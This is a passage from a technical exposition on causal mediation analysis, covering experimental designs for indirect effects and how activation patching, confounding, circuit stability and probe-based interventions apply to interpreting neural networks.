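In the first experiment everyone finds work, with or without the workshop, so the total effect is zero. In the second, half the people in every group find work, so the controlled direct effect is also zero. Subtracting one from the other gives an indirect effect of zero. But if people attended the workshop and kept the confidence they would have had without it, nobody would find work, so the true indirect effect with the workshop in place is 100 percentage points.

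### What the parallel design adds in numbers

A researcher who is unwilling to assume that there are no interactions can still calculate bounds, the smallest and largest indirect effects that fit her data. Imai and colleagues show that, when the mediator and outcome each have two values, randomising the treatment alone gives bounds that always include zero. The parallel design sometimes gives bounds that exclude zero.

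Imai and colleagues illustrate this with the immigration experiment. Of the 68 people who read a negative story about a Latino immigrant, 60.3% were anxious and 82.4% opposed immigration. Of the 198 people who read other versions, 32.8% were anxious and 64.1% opposed immigration. Nobody has run the second experiment that the parallel design needs, so they simulated a population that could have produced these results and calculated what each design would reveal about it. In the "encouragement" version, the experimenters nudge people's anxiety up or down at random because they cannot set it directly.

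| Indirect effect through anxiety (percentage points) | With the threatening story | With the other stories |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the simulated population | 30.1 | −4.5 |
| Bounds, only the story randomised | −17.5 to 82.5 | −64.2 to 35.9 |
| Bounds, parallel design | 9.0 to 69.3 | −36.2 to 35.8 |
| Bounds, parallel encouragement design | 2.6 to 71.8 | −40.3 to 35.9 |

With the threatening story, the bounds from both new designs show that the indirect effect is positive but leave its size very uncertain. These bounds are for a very large sample, and sampling error would widen them. The simulation shows that the parallel design can determine the sign of an effect, but it is not evidence about how anxiety affects real voters.

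### The manipulation must work only through the mediator

All of these calculations assume that the manipulation affects the outcome only by changing the mediator. The notation *Y(t, m)* already implies this. Imai and colleagues write that without this assumption, the second experiment "provides no information about causal mechanisms".

David Draper, a discussant, gives an example where the assumption is implausible. The treatment is a talk therapy meant to prevent unplanned pregnancies, the mediator is whether a man takes a contraceptive pill, and the outcome is his number of sexual partners. A man who chooses to take the pill probably behaves differently from one who takes it because an experimenter assigned it to him. Donald Rubin adds that if different ways of forcing the mediator to a value lead to different outcomes, *Y(t, m)* has no single value.

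The assumption is more plausible when participants cannot tell that anyone is manipulating them. In a study by Knoch and colleagues, participants received fair or unfair offers to split a sum of money and could reject them, in which case neither side got anything. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether the pulses were real, so the study came close to meeting this requirement of the parallel design. But the disruption had a smaller effect on responses to fair offers than to unfair ones, so the treatment and mediator interacted, which violates the design's other requirement.

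### The crossover design

The **crossover design** does not need to rule out interactions, because it tries to produce the hybrid outcome *Y(1, M(0))* directly. It has two periods:

1. The researcher assigns each person to treatment or control at random, then records her mediator and outcome.
2. She gives each person the opposite treatment, sets the mediator to the value it had in the first period, and records the outcome again.

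For people who begin without the workshop, the researcher observes *M(0)* in the first period and *Y(1, M(0))* in the second. To get the indirect effect with the workshop in place, she subtracts their average second-period outcome from the average first-period outcome of people who began with the workshop.

The design still requires that the manipulation affect the outcome only through the mediator, that the first period not influence the second, and that average outcomes not drift over time. The second condition is hard to meet with job seekers, because someone who has attended a workshop cannot undo having attended. As a partial check, the researcher can leave the mediator unmanipulated for some people in the second period and see whether their outcomes match those of people who received the same treatment in the first.

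Imai and colleagues find a better candidate in research on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Because they invented the qualifications, they measured the controlled direct effect of race at levels they had chosen. The racial gap was larger for better-qualified applicants. Imai and colleagues suggest using the real résumés of African American applicants, sending some unchanged and others with a white-sounding name. This would keep qualifications at their natural level without anyone setting them. Sending the two versions to different employers would prevent the first from influencing the response to the second.

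### Cross-world independence

The second condition of sequential ignorability contains two different claims about people with treatment *t*. One is that their mediator *M(t)* is unrelated to their outcomes *Y(t, m)* under the same treatment. The other, **cross-world independence**, is that *M(t)* is also unrelated to *Y(t′, m)*, their outcomes under the other treatment. This second claim links two possible worlds, and researchers never observe a person under treatment *t* with the mediator value she would have had under *t′*.

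In the discussion of Imai and colleagues' paper, Thomas Richardson and James Robins point out that the parallel design can test the first claim. The researcher compares people who developed high confidence on their own with people she assigned to have it. If their outcomes differ and the manipulation works only through confidence, something confounds confidence and employment. The cross-world claim has no such test.

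A made-up example shows why. Suppose that half of people are confident without the workshop and half with it, and that the one tells you nothing about the other. Nobody finds work without the workshop. Now compare two populations:

- In population A, people who attend find work only if their confidence is at the level it would have had without the workshop. Perhaps people do best at the level they are used to.
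- In population B, a random half of those who attend find work, whatever their confidence.

Both experiments in the parallel design would give the same results for A and B, however large the sample. Nobody finds work without the workshop, and half of those who attend find work at each level of confidence, whether that level was their own or assigned. But the average of *Y(1, M(0))* is 100% in A and 50% in B, so the indirect effect with the workshop in place is −50 percentage points in A and zero in B.

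The crossover design tests the same person a second time, with her confidence set to its earlier level. Vanessa Didelez comments that this comes close to observing the hybrid outcome. But that is true only if the person is effectively unchanged in the second period, which is again an assumption.

### The recanting witness

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) ask when controlled experiments can identify the effect along some causal paths but not others. Identification fails when there is a **recanting witness**, a variable that the treatment affects and that lies both on the path of interest and on a path around the mediator.

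Mood after the workshop, the confounder discussed in the previous section, is an example. It affects employment both through confidence, which counts towards the indirect effect, and directly, which does not. In *Y(1, M(0))*, mood must therefore take two values at once, its no-workshop value on the path through confidence and its workshop value on the direct path.

Randomising confidence doesn't help, because it cuts the link between mood and confidence the researcher needs to know about. Randomising mood as well would show what each mood does, but not how the same person's two moods are related. She could still try to answer a narrower question by estimating the effect that reaches confidence without passing through mood.

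*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that does not use cross-world quantities or interventions on the mediator, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. Didelez describes a related experiment in which researchers separate the parts of a treatment. A placebo pill, for example, produces the expectations that come with taking a drug but leaves out the active ingredient. Similarly, a trial could offer job seekers the sessions on coping with setbacks without those on job-search skills.

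The interventionist theory and the older one remain closely connected except when there is a recanting witness. Side effects can be one in a drug trial, because they may affect a patient's health directly and may also change her expectations by revealing that she is taking the real drug.

### The case for manipulating the mediator anyway

Some discussants concluded that researchers should give up on natural indirect effects, and Didelez asked what practical question these effects answer that simpler quantities do not. Imai and colleagues replied that scientists want to understand the world as well as change it. Someone deciding whether to fund job training for minority applicants needs a controlled effect, but natural effects describe the process that already exists, including whether employers reject African American applicants because of their race or their perceived qualifications.

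They also argue that few studies in the social and medical sciences would survive if untestable assumptions were enough to discredit them. This is a fair reason to attempt such studies, but it does not make the assumptions in any particular study more likely to be true. A better argument is that the experimenter has some control over whether her design's assumptions hold. She cannot change whether cheerful people tend to be confident, but she can disguise a manipulation, make it gentler or allow more time between two periods.

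The designs also lose little information. Each includes an ordinary randomised experiment, and the parallel design also lets the researcher estimate the controlled direct effect, test for confounding and sometimes determine the sign of the indirect effect. The main drawback is lower statistical power, because the researcher must divide her participants among more groups. Booil Jo, another discussant, notes that many medical studies cannot recruit enough people for this.

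Few researchers have tried to manipulate the mediator in people. *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy and their implications for theories*, a systematic review, found that almost all the studies it covered lacked a clear experimental manipulation of the mediator. Fabrizia Mealli, who opened the discussion of Imai and colleagues' paper, thought their designs were most convincing in settings like the hiring study, where the researcher does not have to manipulate a human being directly.

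## Setting a unit's activation: what becomes unnecessary and what does not

A researcher who works on a neural network can compute *Y(t, M(t′))* for a given input, whereas a social scientist has to infer its average from other people's outcomes. The argument has three premises:

1. The network's output is a fixed function of its input, its weights and, if it picks words at random, the seed of its random number generator.
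2. The researcher can overwrite an activation without changing anything upstream, meaning anything that went into computing it.
3. She can run the same input again.

If these premises hold, the researcher can run the input under treatment *t′*, store the mediator's value, run the same input under *t* with the mediator set to that value, and record the output. She does not need to assume sequential ignorability, because she never substitutes one prompt's output for another's. For raw units, the premises hold closely enough for most experiments, though each needs a qualification.

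### The patching procedure

Researchers had changed activations before 2020. The history in Mueller and colleagues mentions a 2018 study that used a probe to modify a network's activations, and others that forced neurons on or off in image generators. Vig and colleagues popularised the approach. For one neuron and the prompt about the nurse, their procedure is as follows:

1. Run "The nurse said that" and record the score, about 0.14.
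2. Run "The man said that" and store the neuron's value at the position of the word "man".
3. Run "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches the neuron at the position of "nurse", replace its value with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new score with 0.14.

Many later papers call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted." *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes a clean run, a corrupted run, and a third run on the corrupted prompt with one component restored to its clean value. It follows Meng and colleagues, who corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the words that name the subject. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the procedure to any set of components, using a switch for each one to set whether it keeps its own value or takes the one from the other prompt.

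The direction of the replacement also determines which version of the indirect effect a researcher measures. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") gives Robins's "pure" version, which is also Pearl's, while putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") gives the "total" version.

### Fixed outputs and rounding errors

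*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as "complete" causal graphs because the graph fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. No hidden cause outside the computation can affect a network's output, whereas a study of job seekers may lack data on a cause such as cheerfulness.

In practice, the same prompt can still give different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

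The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting differences are in the last digits, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are close. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a run can be deterministic for a given batch and still vary depending on which batch a request is in.

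The output therefore depends on the batch as well as the hardware and software. A researcher who runs the model on her own machine can keep all three the same. She can also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical responses, although in a separate speed test a similar setup took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. To check for numerical error, she can patch an activation with its own value. Any change in the output is numerical error, and effects smaller than that change in the same experiment mean little.

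Random sampling needs separate treatment. Vig and colleagues avoid sampling by using the model's probabilities as the outcome. If the outcome is generated text, the researcher can fix the seed or average over many seeds.

### Overwriting one value

Praise that makes a job seeker confident may also cheer her up, but overwriting a neuron's activation directly changes only that activation. Earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer keep their values. Later activations may change, but only because the neuron's did, so those changes are part of its effect.

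Later layers also receive only a number from the unit, so they compute the same result whether that number came from this prompt, came from another prompt or was set by the researcher. Rubin's worry that the outcome might depend on how an experimenter forced the mediator to its value therefore does not apply to a raw unit.

Patching during generation is complicated because each word a language model produces becomes part of its input. If a patch changes the first word of a response, the activations at the next position will differ before the researcher has changed them directly. One remedy is to supply the same later text in both runs. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that used a common ending of six tokens. The experimenters also patched the residual stream before the layer's attention block ran, so that later positions could draw on the new value.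 Supplying the same text means that the measured effect excludes anything the patch would have caused by changing the model's choice of words. Alternatively, the researcher can patch only within the prompt and treat the whole response as the outcome.

Patching may also put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, with one activation from a sentence about a man and the rest from a sentence about a nurse. The result is still the correct value of *Y(t, M(t′))*, which by definition combines two inputs, but it may be a poor guide to what the network does without patching.

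### Running the same prompt again

The "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe the same person under two treatments at once. Vig and colleagues write that their method does not have this problem. Even a crossover design cannot return a job seeker to her state before the workshop, but a network's weights do not change when it processes a prompt, so each run starts from the same state.

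This applies to a model by itself. If the system around it saves notes between sessions or searches the web, the researcher must also restore the notes and search results. She also needs access to the activations, which companies do not provide if they sell only the model's text output.

Rerunning the prompt also solves the problem of the recanting witness, which was mood in the job-search example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every component of a transformer has such a variable, because the residual stream carries information from earlier components both into the component and around it.

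*Y(1, M(0))* depends on a job seeker's mood under treatment and under control, and no study can record both. In a network, the researcher can run both prompts. When she patches the neuron's "nurse" value into the "man" prompt, the earlier activations keep their "man" values along every path that bypasses the neuron, while the patched value already reflects their "nurse" values. She doesn't need to know how the two sets of values are related, because the computation uses the actual values from both prompts. The result can still depend on the state of the other components, but that is interaction rather than confounding.

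### A confounder inside a small network

The equations that misled the regression can serve as a very small network:

*M = T + U + e*

*Y = U + e′*

*T* is now the word that the researcher changes, *M* is a neuron and *Y* is the output score. *U* is an earlier activation that responds to something else in the prompt, perhaps its politeness, and *e* and *e′* depend on other details of the wording. The neuron has no effect on the score. Here are two prompts with made-up values:

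| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| *U*, *e*, *e′* | 2, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| *M* when *T* = 0 | 3 | −1 |
| *Y* when *T* = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *M* when *T* = 1 | 4 | 0 |
| *Y* when *T* = 0 and *M* has its *T* = 1 value | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who only compared the prompts would see that the neuron's activation is higher by 4 in prompt A and the score is higher by 2. She would conclude that each unit of *M* adds 0.5 to the score, the same false value the regression gave. Patching correctly gives an effect of zero for both prompts. *U* still affects both *M* and *Y*, but it has the same value in the two runs she compares for each prompt, so it can't account for any difference between them.

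The method also detects an effect when there is one. If the second equation were *Y = 0.3M + U + e′*, overwriting *M* with a value one unit higher would raise the score by 0.3 in either prompt, while comparing the prompts with each other would give an estimate of 0.8. The researcher does not have to measure *U*, or even know that it exists, whether or not *M* affects *Y*.

### Prompts that respond differently

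In studies of people, separate experiments on the effect of a workshop on the mediator and the effect of the mediator on getting a job can miss an indirect effect, because the product of the two average effects may not equal the average of each person's product.

Patching computes the effect through the neuron for each prompt before averaging. Suppose that changing "nurse" to "man" raises a neuron's activation by one unit in half of the prompts and lowers it by one unit in the rest, and that each one-unit increase raises the score by one in the first half and lowers it by one in the second. Setting the neuron to its stored value reproduces its change for each prompt, and the later layers turn that into a change in score. The score rises by one in every prompt, so the average effect is +1.

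The same reasoning applies to the two made-up populations that the parallel design could not tell apart. If their members were prompts, a researcher could measure *Y(1, M(0))* for each prompt and distinguish the populations without assuming cross-world independence.

She gives up this advantage if she uses mediation formulas without intervening. *CausalPrune* (2026) describes a method that saves computation in models that process images and text by dropping the pieces of an image that have little effect on the output. The paper derives direct and indirect effects from Pearl's formulas and notes that they are "computable from the model's forward pass without any interventions". The derivation assumes cross-world independence, which a patching experiment would not need. The formulas use the mediator's distribution across inputs, and the rest of the image can affect both the mediator and the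 output, so it may confound them as *U* did in the comparison of prompts A and B.

### Adjusting for the topic of conversation

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue that confounding is also a problem for research on networks, and that activation patching does not remove it. They focus on locating the parts of a model responsible for toxic language, which is more common in some topics, such as politics, than in others. A component that is active whenever the topic is politics will often be active when the output is toxic, even if it contributes nothing to the toxicity.

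In their causal diagram, the prompt is the treatment, the activations of one MLP are the mediator, and the toxicity of the response is the outcome. The topic is a confounder that affects both the prompt and the outcome. They had two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic.

The topics are three clusters of prompts, formed by converting each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers with RoBERTa, another language model, and grouping the vectors. The rates of toxic responses in the clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. Topic defined this way is only weakly related to toxicity.

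Fotouhi and colleagues recorded activations but did not set any. Their estimate uses a weighting formula that Huber, Hsu and colleagues (2020) developed in *Direct and indirect effects of continuous treatments* for treatments that come in amounts, such as hours of job training. In the job-search example, weighting changes how much each recorded case counts without changing anyone's confidence. The average of *Y(1, M(0))* is estimated from the people who attended the workshop, 80% of whom are confident. Each confident person counts as half a person and each unconfident person as three. The reweighted group is 40% confident, the same share as without the workshop, and its employment rate is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%, as before.

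The method is attractive for research on networks because it is fast, needing only one run per prompt. For each MLP, Fotouhi and colleagues weighted the toxic responses by how well their activations fitted other prompts in the data, both with and without the topic in the formula. When they included the topic, the estimated effects were more evenly spread over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears.

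This comparison is between two versions of the weighting formula, so it is not evidence that patching gives wrong answers. Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They plan to intervene directly by masking the units they identified and checking whether toxicity falls.

### Whether topic can confound a fixed prompt

The weighting formula requires the assumptions that patching avoids. Huber, Hsu and colleagues assume both parts of sequential ignorability, as well as overlap, which means that for any values of the mediator and covariates, the data must include cases at every level of the treatment. They note that overlap becomes more demanding as the number of mediators grows. That number can be large in a language model, where an MLP's output has 1,536 activations in Bloomz and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini.

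Suppose first that the treatment is the exact text of the prompt. A language model receives nothing else, so the topic can affect the response only through the text, and the diagram needs no separate arrow from topic to response. An activation within the prompt is fixed by the text, so it cannot be correlated with anything across runs of the same prompt. The second part of sequential ignorability is then trivially true, but overlap fails completely because a full set of activations will usually match only the prompt that produced it.

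Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may fail for this reason. To reduce the problem, they compress each prompt's description and its activations to 25 numbers each, so that activations from one prompt could plausibly have come from another. However, two prompts with the same 25 numbers may differ in topic, in tone or by a single insult. These differences can affect both the activations and the response, and they are now confounders because the compression discarded the information needed to hold them fixed. Adjusting for three broad clusters restores only a small part of that information.

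Keeping more of the prompt therefore makes ignorability more plausible but worsens overlap, and compressing the prompt does the reverse. Patching needs neither assumption, because it creates the combination of prompt and activation that the data lack.

Fotouhi and colleagues recorded the activations while the models were generating their responses. Once a model has produced a toxic word, it processes that word before choosing the next one, so an activation recorded after that word may be an effect of the toxicity instead of a cause.

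The concern about topic does apply to patching, in another form. If a researcher takes a neuron's value from a toxic prompt about politics and puts it into a polite prompt about gardening, the output may change because the neuron carries information about toxicity or about politics. The measured effect is a real effect of the swap. It is misleading only if she describes it as the effect of toxicity, since the prompts also differed in topic. She can address this in the experiment's design by pairing toxic and polite prompts on the same topic.

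### Averages over the chosen prompts

Patching measures a unit's effect exactly for one prompt and one replacement value. Researchers usually want to understand a behaviour in general, such as how much of a model's gender bias passes through one neuron, so they average over many prompts. That average depends on which prompts they choose.

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts for their work on neurons. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the average total effect was about 112 on these prompts, and 0.25 and 0.10 on two other collections of sentences about pronouns and occupations. All three numbers measure gender bias in the same model, but Vig and colleagues caution that the collections are too different for the effect sizes to be compared.

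Prompts from a single source also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe a component's effect as exact for a fixed pair of prompts but a random variable over the population of prompts. They computed the exact effect of each connection between components in the smallest GPT-2 model for each prompt pair. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean.

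For a single connection, this much variation is manageable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Unlike the bias from a confounder, this error shrinks as the researcher adds prompts. The variation between prompts remains, because it reflects real differences in how the network handles its inputs. An average can hide these differences, so the spread is worth reporting too.

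The uncertainty matters more when researchers use the averages to pick out a **circuit**, a small subnetwork that they think is responsible for a behaviour. Whether a connection near the cut-off is included may depend on the sample of prompts. Patching every connection exactly takes about two runs per connection per prompt, so most researchers approximate the effects from gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small changes. Méloux and colleagues found that with one common approximation the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

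To see how much this affects circuits, they bootstrapped each dataset 100 times, sampling from it with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap was 0.561. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.799. The choice of settings could matter even more. For one model and task, they kept the same approximation but combined the effects across prompts by their median instead of their sum, and took replacement values from the corrupted prompts instead of using an average. The resulting circuit's overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

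These circuits came from approximations, so their instability does not measure the error in patching itself. The exact calculations covered only the smallest GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues argue that any method for finding circuits must average over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cut-off, which can turn small fluctuations into large differences between circuits.

They recommend that researchers report the overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the replacement values. Changing the amount of noise they added to make the corrupted prompts changed the circuit, because a component that passes on small changes to the input may not be the one that passes on large changes.

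## A concept as mediator: one probe reading, many activation states

A linear probe's reading is *z = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …*, where *h* is the activation vector and *w* holds the probe's weights. Different activation vectors can give the same reading. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 activations at each token position. Setting *z* to 5 puts one condition on those 768 numbers, and infinitely many vectors satisfy it. The later layers receive *h*, not *z*, so the output can depend on which of these vectors the researcher chooses.

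She could avoid choosing by copying the whole vector from a prompt on which the probe reads 5. This is a well-defined intervention, but it also copies everything else in the vector, such as information about topic or tone. She would then be measuring the effect of the whole vector, which may be very different from the effect of the concept.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines described this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). They imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to these researchers, total cholesterol combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

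Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation **ambiguous** when the value chosen for a variable leaves open the values of the underlying variables that have the effects. They give these made-up probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

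In their imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower this rate to 10% or raise it to 80%. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the rate is about 61%, because 73% of them have high LDL. Nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease in this example, yet the observed 61% differs from the result of either intervention.

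A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial's drug happened to produce high HDL and low LDL, the researchers would report a rate of 10%, and they could not tell from their data that another drug could have led to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider such an answer misleading. They would accept the full range of possible effects, an answer that weights those effects by prior beliefs, or "can't tell".

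The ambiguity disappears if the two ways of reaching medium cholesterol have the same effect. In another version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 10% at low total cholesterol, 30% at medium and 80% at high, whatever the mixture. Setting the total to medium then gives 30% however the researcher does it. But the example also includes a different disease that only HDL causes. Its probability is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if HDL is low, so the effect of medium cholesterol on this disease is still ambiguous. Similarly, setting a probe's reading might have a definite effect on one output score and an ambiguous effect on another.

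Such agreement also requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. The faithfulness assumption, which is standard in causal inference, normally excludes exact coincidences of this kind, so Spirtes and Scheines had to modify it to allow for this one.

### A rule for setting the components

Social scientists often study causes that are totals of this sort, such as years of education, calories eaten or a country's GDP. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue that "any causal claim about any aggregate treatment" presupposes a rule for setting its components, even if nobody states it. They write the rule as a probability distribution, *P\*(a₁, …, aₖ; a)*, which gives the chance of each combination of component values when a researcher sets the aggregate to *a*. For medium cholesterol, one rule is "always high HDL and low LDL", and another is "toss a coin between the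 two mixtures".

Researchers usually describe an effect with one number, such as the extra income from a year of education. For this number to have its usual meaning, the rule must satisfy three conditions:

- **Surgicality.** The intervention sets the components itself, so that they no longer depend on their usual causes.
- **The aggregation rule.** The component values always combine to give the chosen aggregate value.
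- **Value independence.** Raising the aggregate by one unit has the same effect from any starting value.

A researcher who overwrites activations with values she chooses meets the surgicality condition. If she instead adds a fixed vector to the activations, they still depend partly on the prompt. This dependence does not cause confounding as long as she compares results for the same prompt with and without the vector.

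Value independence can fail even in a linear system. Tsao and colleagues give an example with two components, where each unit of the first adds 2 to the outcome and each unit of the second adds 3. To set a given total, their rule draws the components as they would be distributed at that total if they were independent, with the first uniform between −2 and 2 and the second uniform between −1 and 1. Raising the total from −2 to −1 adds 2.5 to the average outcome, because on average each component supplies half of the increase. Raising it from −0.9 to 0.1 adds only 2, because on average the first component supplies all of the increase.

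### Selecting cases instead of setting values

Looking for cases in which the aggregate already has the desired value does not remove the need for a rule. Tsao and colleagues point out that this is sampling, not intervention. If a researcher compares a network's outputs between prompts on which the probe reads 5 and prompts on which it reads 4, whatever gave the components their values in those prompts may also affect the outcome.

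Suppose, for example, that two activations and an output score come about as follows:

*h₁ = U + e₁*

*h₂ = U + e₂*

*y = U + e′*

As before, *U* could be the prompt's politeness, and the *e* terms are unrelated details of the wording. *U*, *e₁* and *e₂* each have a variance of 1, and the probe reads *z = h₁ + h₂*. Neither activation affects the score. Across prompts, however, the slope of *y* on *z* is:

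*Cov(z, y) / Var(z) = 2 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 1/3*

The comparison suggests that each unit of *z* adds a third of a unit to the score. Overwriting *h₁* and *h₂* would show that the true effect is zero. The confounding that patching removed has returned because the researcher is again comparing different prompts. Selection also depends on overlap, because the researcher can't select prompts with a reading of 50 if no prompt produces one.

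Tsao and colleagues describe a compromise that they call the "natural" rule. The researcher uses existing cases to find the typical mixture of components for each value of the aggregate, then sets the components to that mixture. Because she sets them herself, the confounding disappears, and in the example above she would correctly find an effect of zero. But the mixture depends on correlations in her data, so a different set of prompts could give a different effect.

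Selection is a problem even without confounding, because two cases whose totals differ by one unit may differ in many other ways. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) calls such comparisons "incongruent" and shows that their number grows much faster than the number of congruent ones as the components become more complex. With ten components that are each on or off, there are 52,920 ways to pair a case that has five on with a case that has four on. Only 1,260 of these pairs, or about 2%, are congruent, meaning that the first case has the same components on as the second plus one more.

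### Two activations and three answers

Now suppose the activations do affect the output. The probe reads *z = h₁ + h₂*, and the rest of the network computes *y = 3h₁ − h₂*. There is no noise or hidden variable, and the researcher knows every weight. She wants to know how *y* changes when she raises *z* by 1.

| Change in *h₁* | Change in *h₂* | Change in *z* | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
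| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | ¾ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a correct result from a perfectly controlled experiment. If she raises *h₁* by *d* and *h₂* by *1 − d*, then *y* changes by *4d − 1*, which can be any number. She can also add 4 to *y* without changing *z* by raising *h₁* by 1 and lowering *h₂* by 1.

Moving both activations equally is the smallest change, in ordinary geometric length, that raises *z* by 1, and it is what she gets by adding a multiple of the probe's own weights. But this choice is not neutral, because which change is smallest depends on the units of the activations. Suppose an otherwise identical network stores *2h₂* in place of *h₂* and halves the later weights on that value to compensate, so that every prompt still gives the same output. The smallest change that raises *z* by 1 now raises *h₁* by 0.8 and the stored value by 0.4, which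 is equivalent to raising the original *h₂* by 0.2. The output rises by 2.2 instead of 1.

Switching to coordinates that include *z* does not help either. If she describes the network by *z* and *h₂*, raising *z* while holding *h₂* fixed means moving *h₁*, and the effect is 3. If she uses *z* and *h₁*, the effect is −1. If she uses *z* and the difference *h₁ − h₂*, it is 1. These are the same three answers as before, and she still has to choose between them, now by deciding what to hold fixed.

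### When every way of raising the reading agrees

Let the probe reading be *z = w · h*, with at least one nonzero weight in *w*, and let the output be linear, *y = v · h*. Every change to *h* that raises *z* by 1 has the same effect on *y* exactly when the output weights are proportional to the probe weights, meaning *v = τw* for some number *τ*.

If *v = τw*, then any change *Δ* with *w · Δ = 1* changes the output by *v · Δ = τ(w · Δ) = τ*.

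For the other direction, suppose that every such change has the same effect:

1. Take a change *Δ* that raises *z* by 1, and a change *n* that leaves *z* alone, so that *w · n = 0*. Then *Δ + n* also raises *z* by 1.
2. *Δ* and *Δ + n* have the same effect on the output, so *v · n = 0*. A change that leaves the reading alone must therefore leave the output alone.
3. Split the output weights into a multiple of *w* and a remainder at right angles to it, *v = τw + r*, where *w · r = 0*.
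4. The remainder *r* is itself a change that leaves *z* alone, so step 2 gives *v · r = 0*. But *v · r* equals *τ(w · r) + r · r*, which is the squared length of *r*. The length of *r* is therefore zero, and *v = τw*.

In the example, *w* is (1, 1) and *v* is (3, −1), so *τ* is 1 and *r* is (2, −2). The output can be written as *y = z + 2(h₁ − h₂)*, where *z* is the probe's reading and the probe ignores *h₁ − h₂*. The possible answers vary because different ways of raising *z* change *h₁ − h₂* by different amounts. If *r* is short and the researcher avoids large changes in directions the probe ignores, the answers will all be close to *τ*.

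Tsao and colleagues call the proportional case **proportional aggregation** and consider it a strong assumption. For education, it would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises later wages as much as an extra year of high school. There is no particular reason to expect a probe's weights to satisfy it, since they are trained to predict a concept, not to match how later layers use the activations. The weights do match if the "probe" is the network's own final step, which computes a token's score as a weighted sum. But then the reading is the outcome itself, so it is trivial to say that it mediates the effect.

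Without proportional weights, a ratio that looks like the effect of *z* may hold only for the change used to calculate it. Tsao and colleagues show this for the usual instrumental-variable estimate in economics, which divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the aggregate. A researcher calculates the same kind of ratio when she edits a prompt and divides the change in the output by the change in the probe's reading. In the two-activation example, an edit that raises the reading by 4 gives a ratio of 8/4 = 2 if *h₁* rises by 3 and *h₂* by 1, but 0/4 = 0 if *h₁* rises by 1 and *h₂* by 3. In a simulation by Tsao and colleagues, the theoretical value of the estimate was 1.5, while the aggregate's actual effect ranged from 0 to 4 depending on the rule for setting the components.

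If several valid instruments give different estimates, the weights cannot be proportional. Equal estimates are weaker evidence that the weights are proportional, because the instruments may move the components in the same proportions.

Most of a network is nonlinear, so the more general requirement is that all activation vectors with the same reading give the same output, meaning that *y* depends on *h* only through *z*. For very small changes to *h*, this requires the gradient of the output to be proportional to *w*. The gradient usually differs between prompts, so *w* may nearly match its direction on one prompt but be far from it on another.

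### Conditions for a well-defined macro-variable

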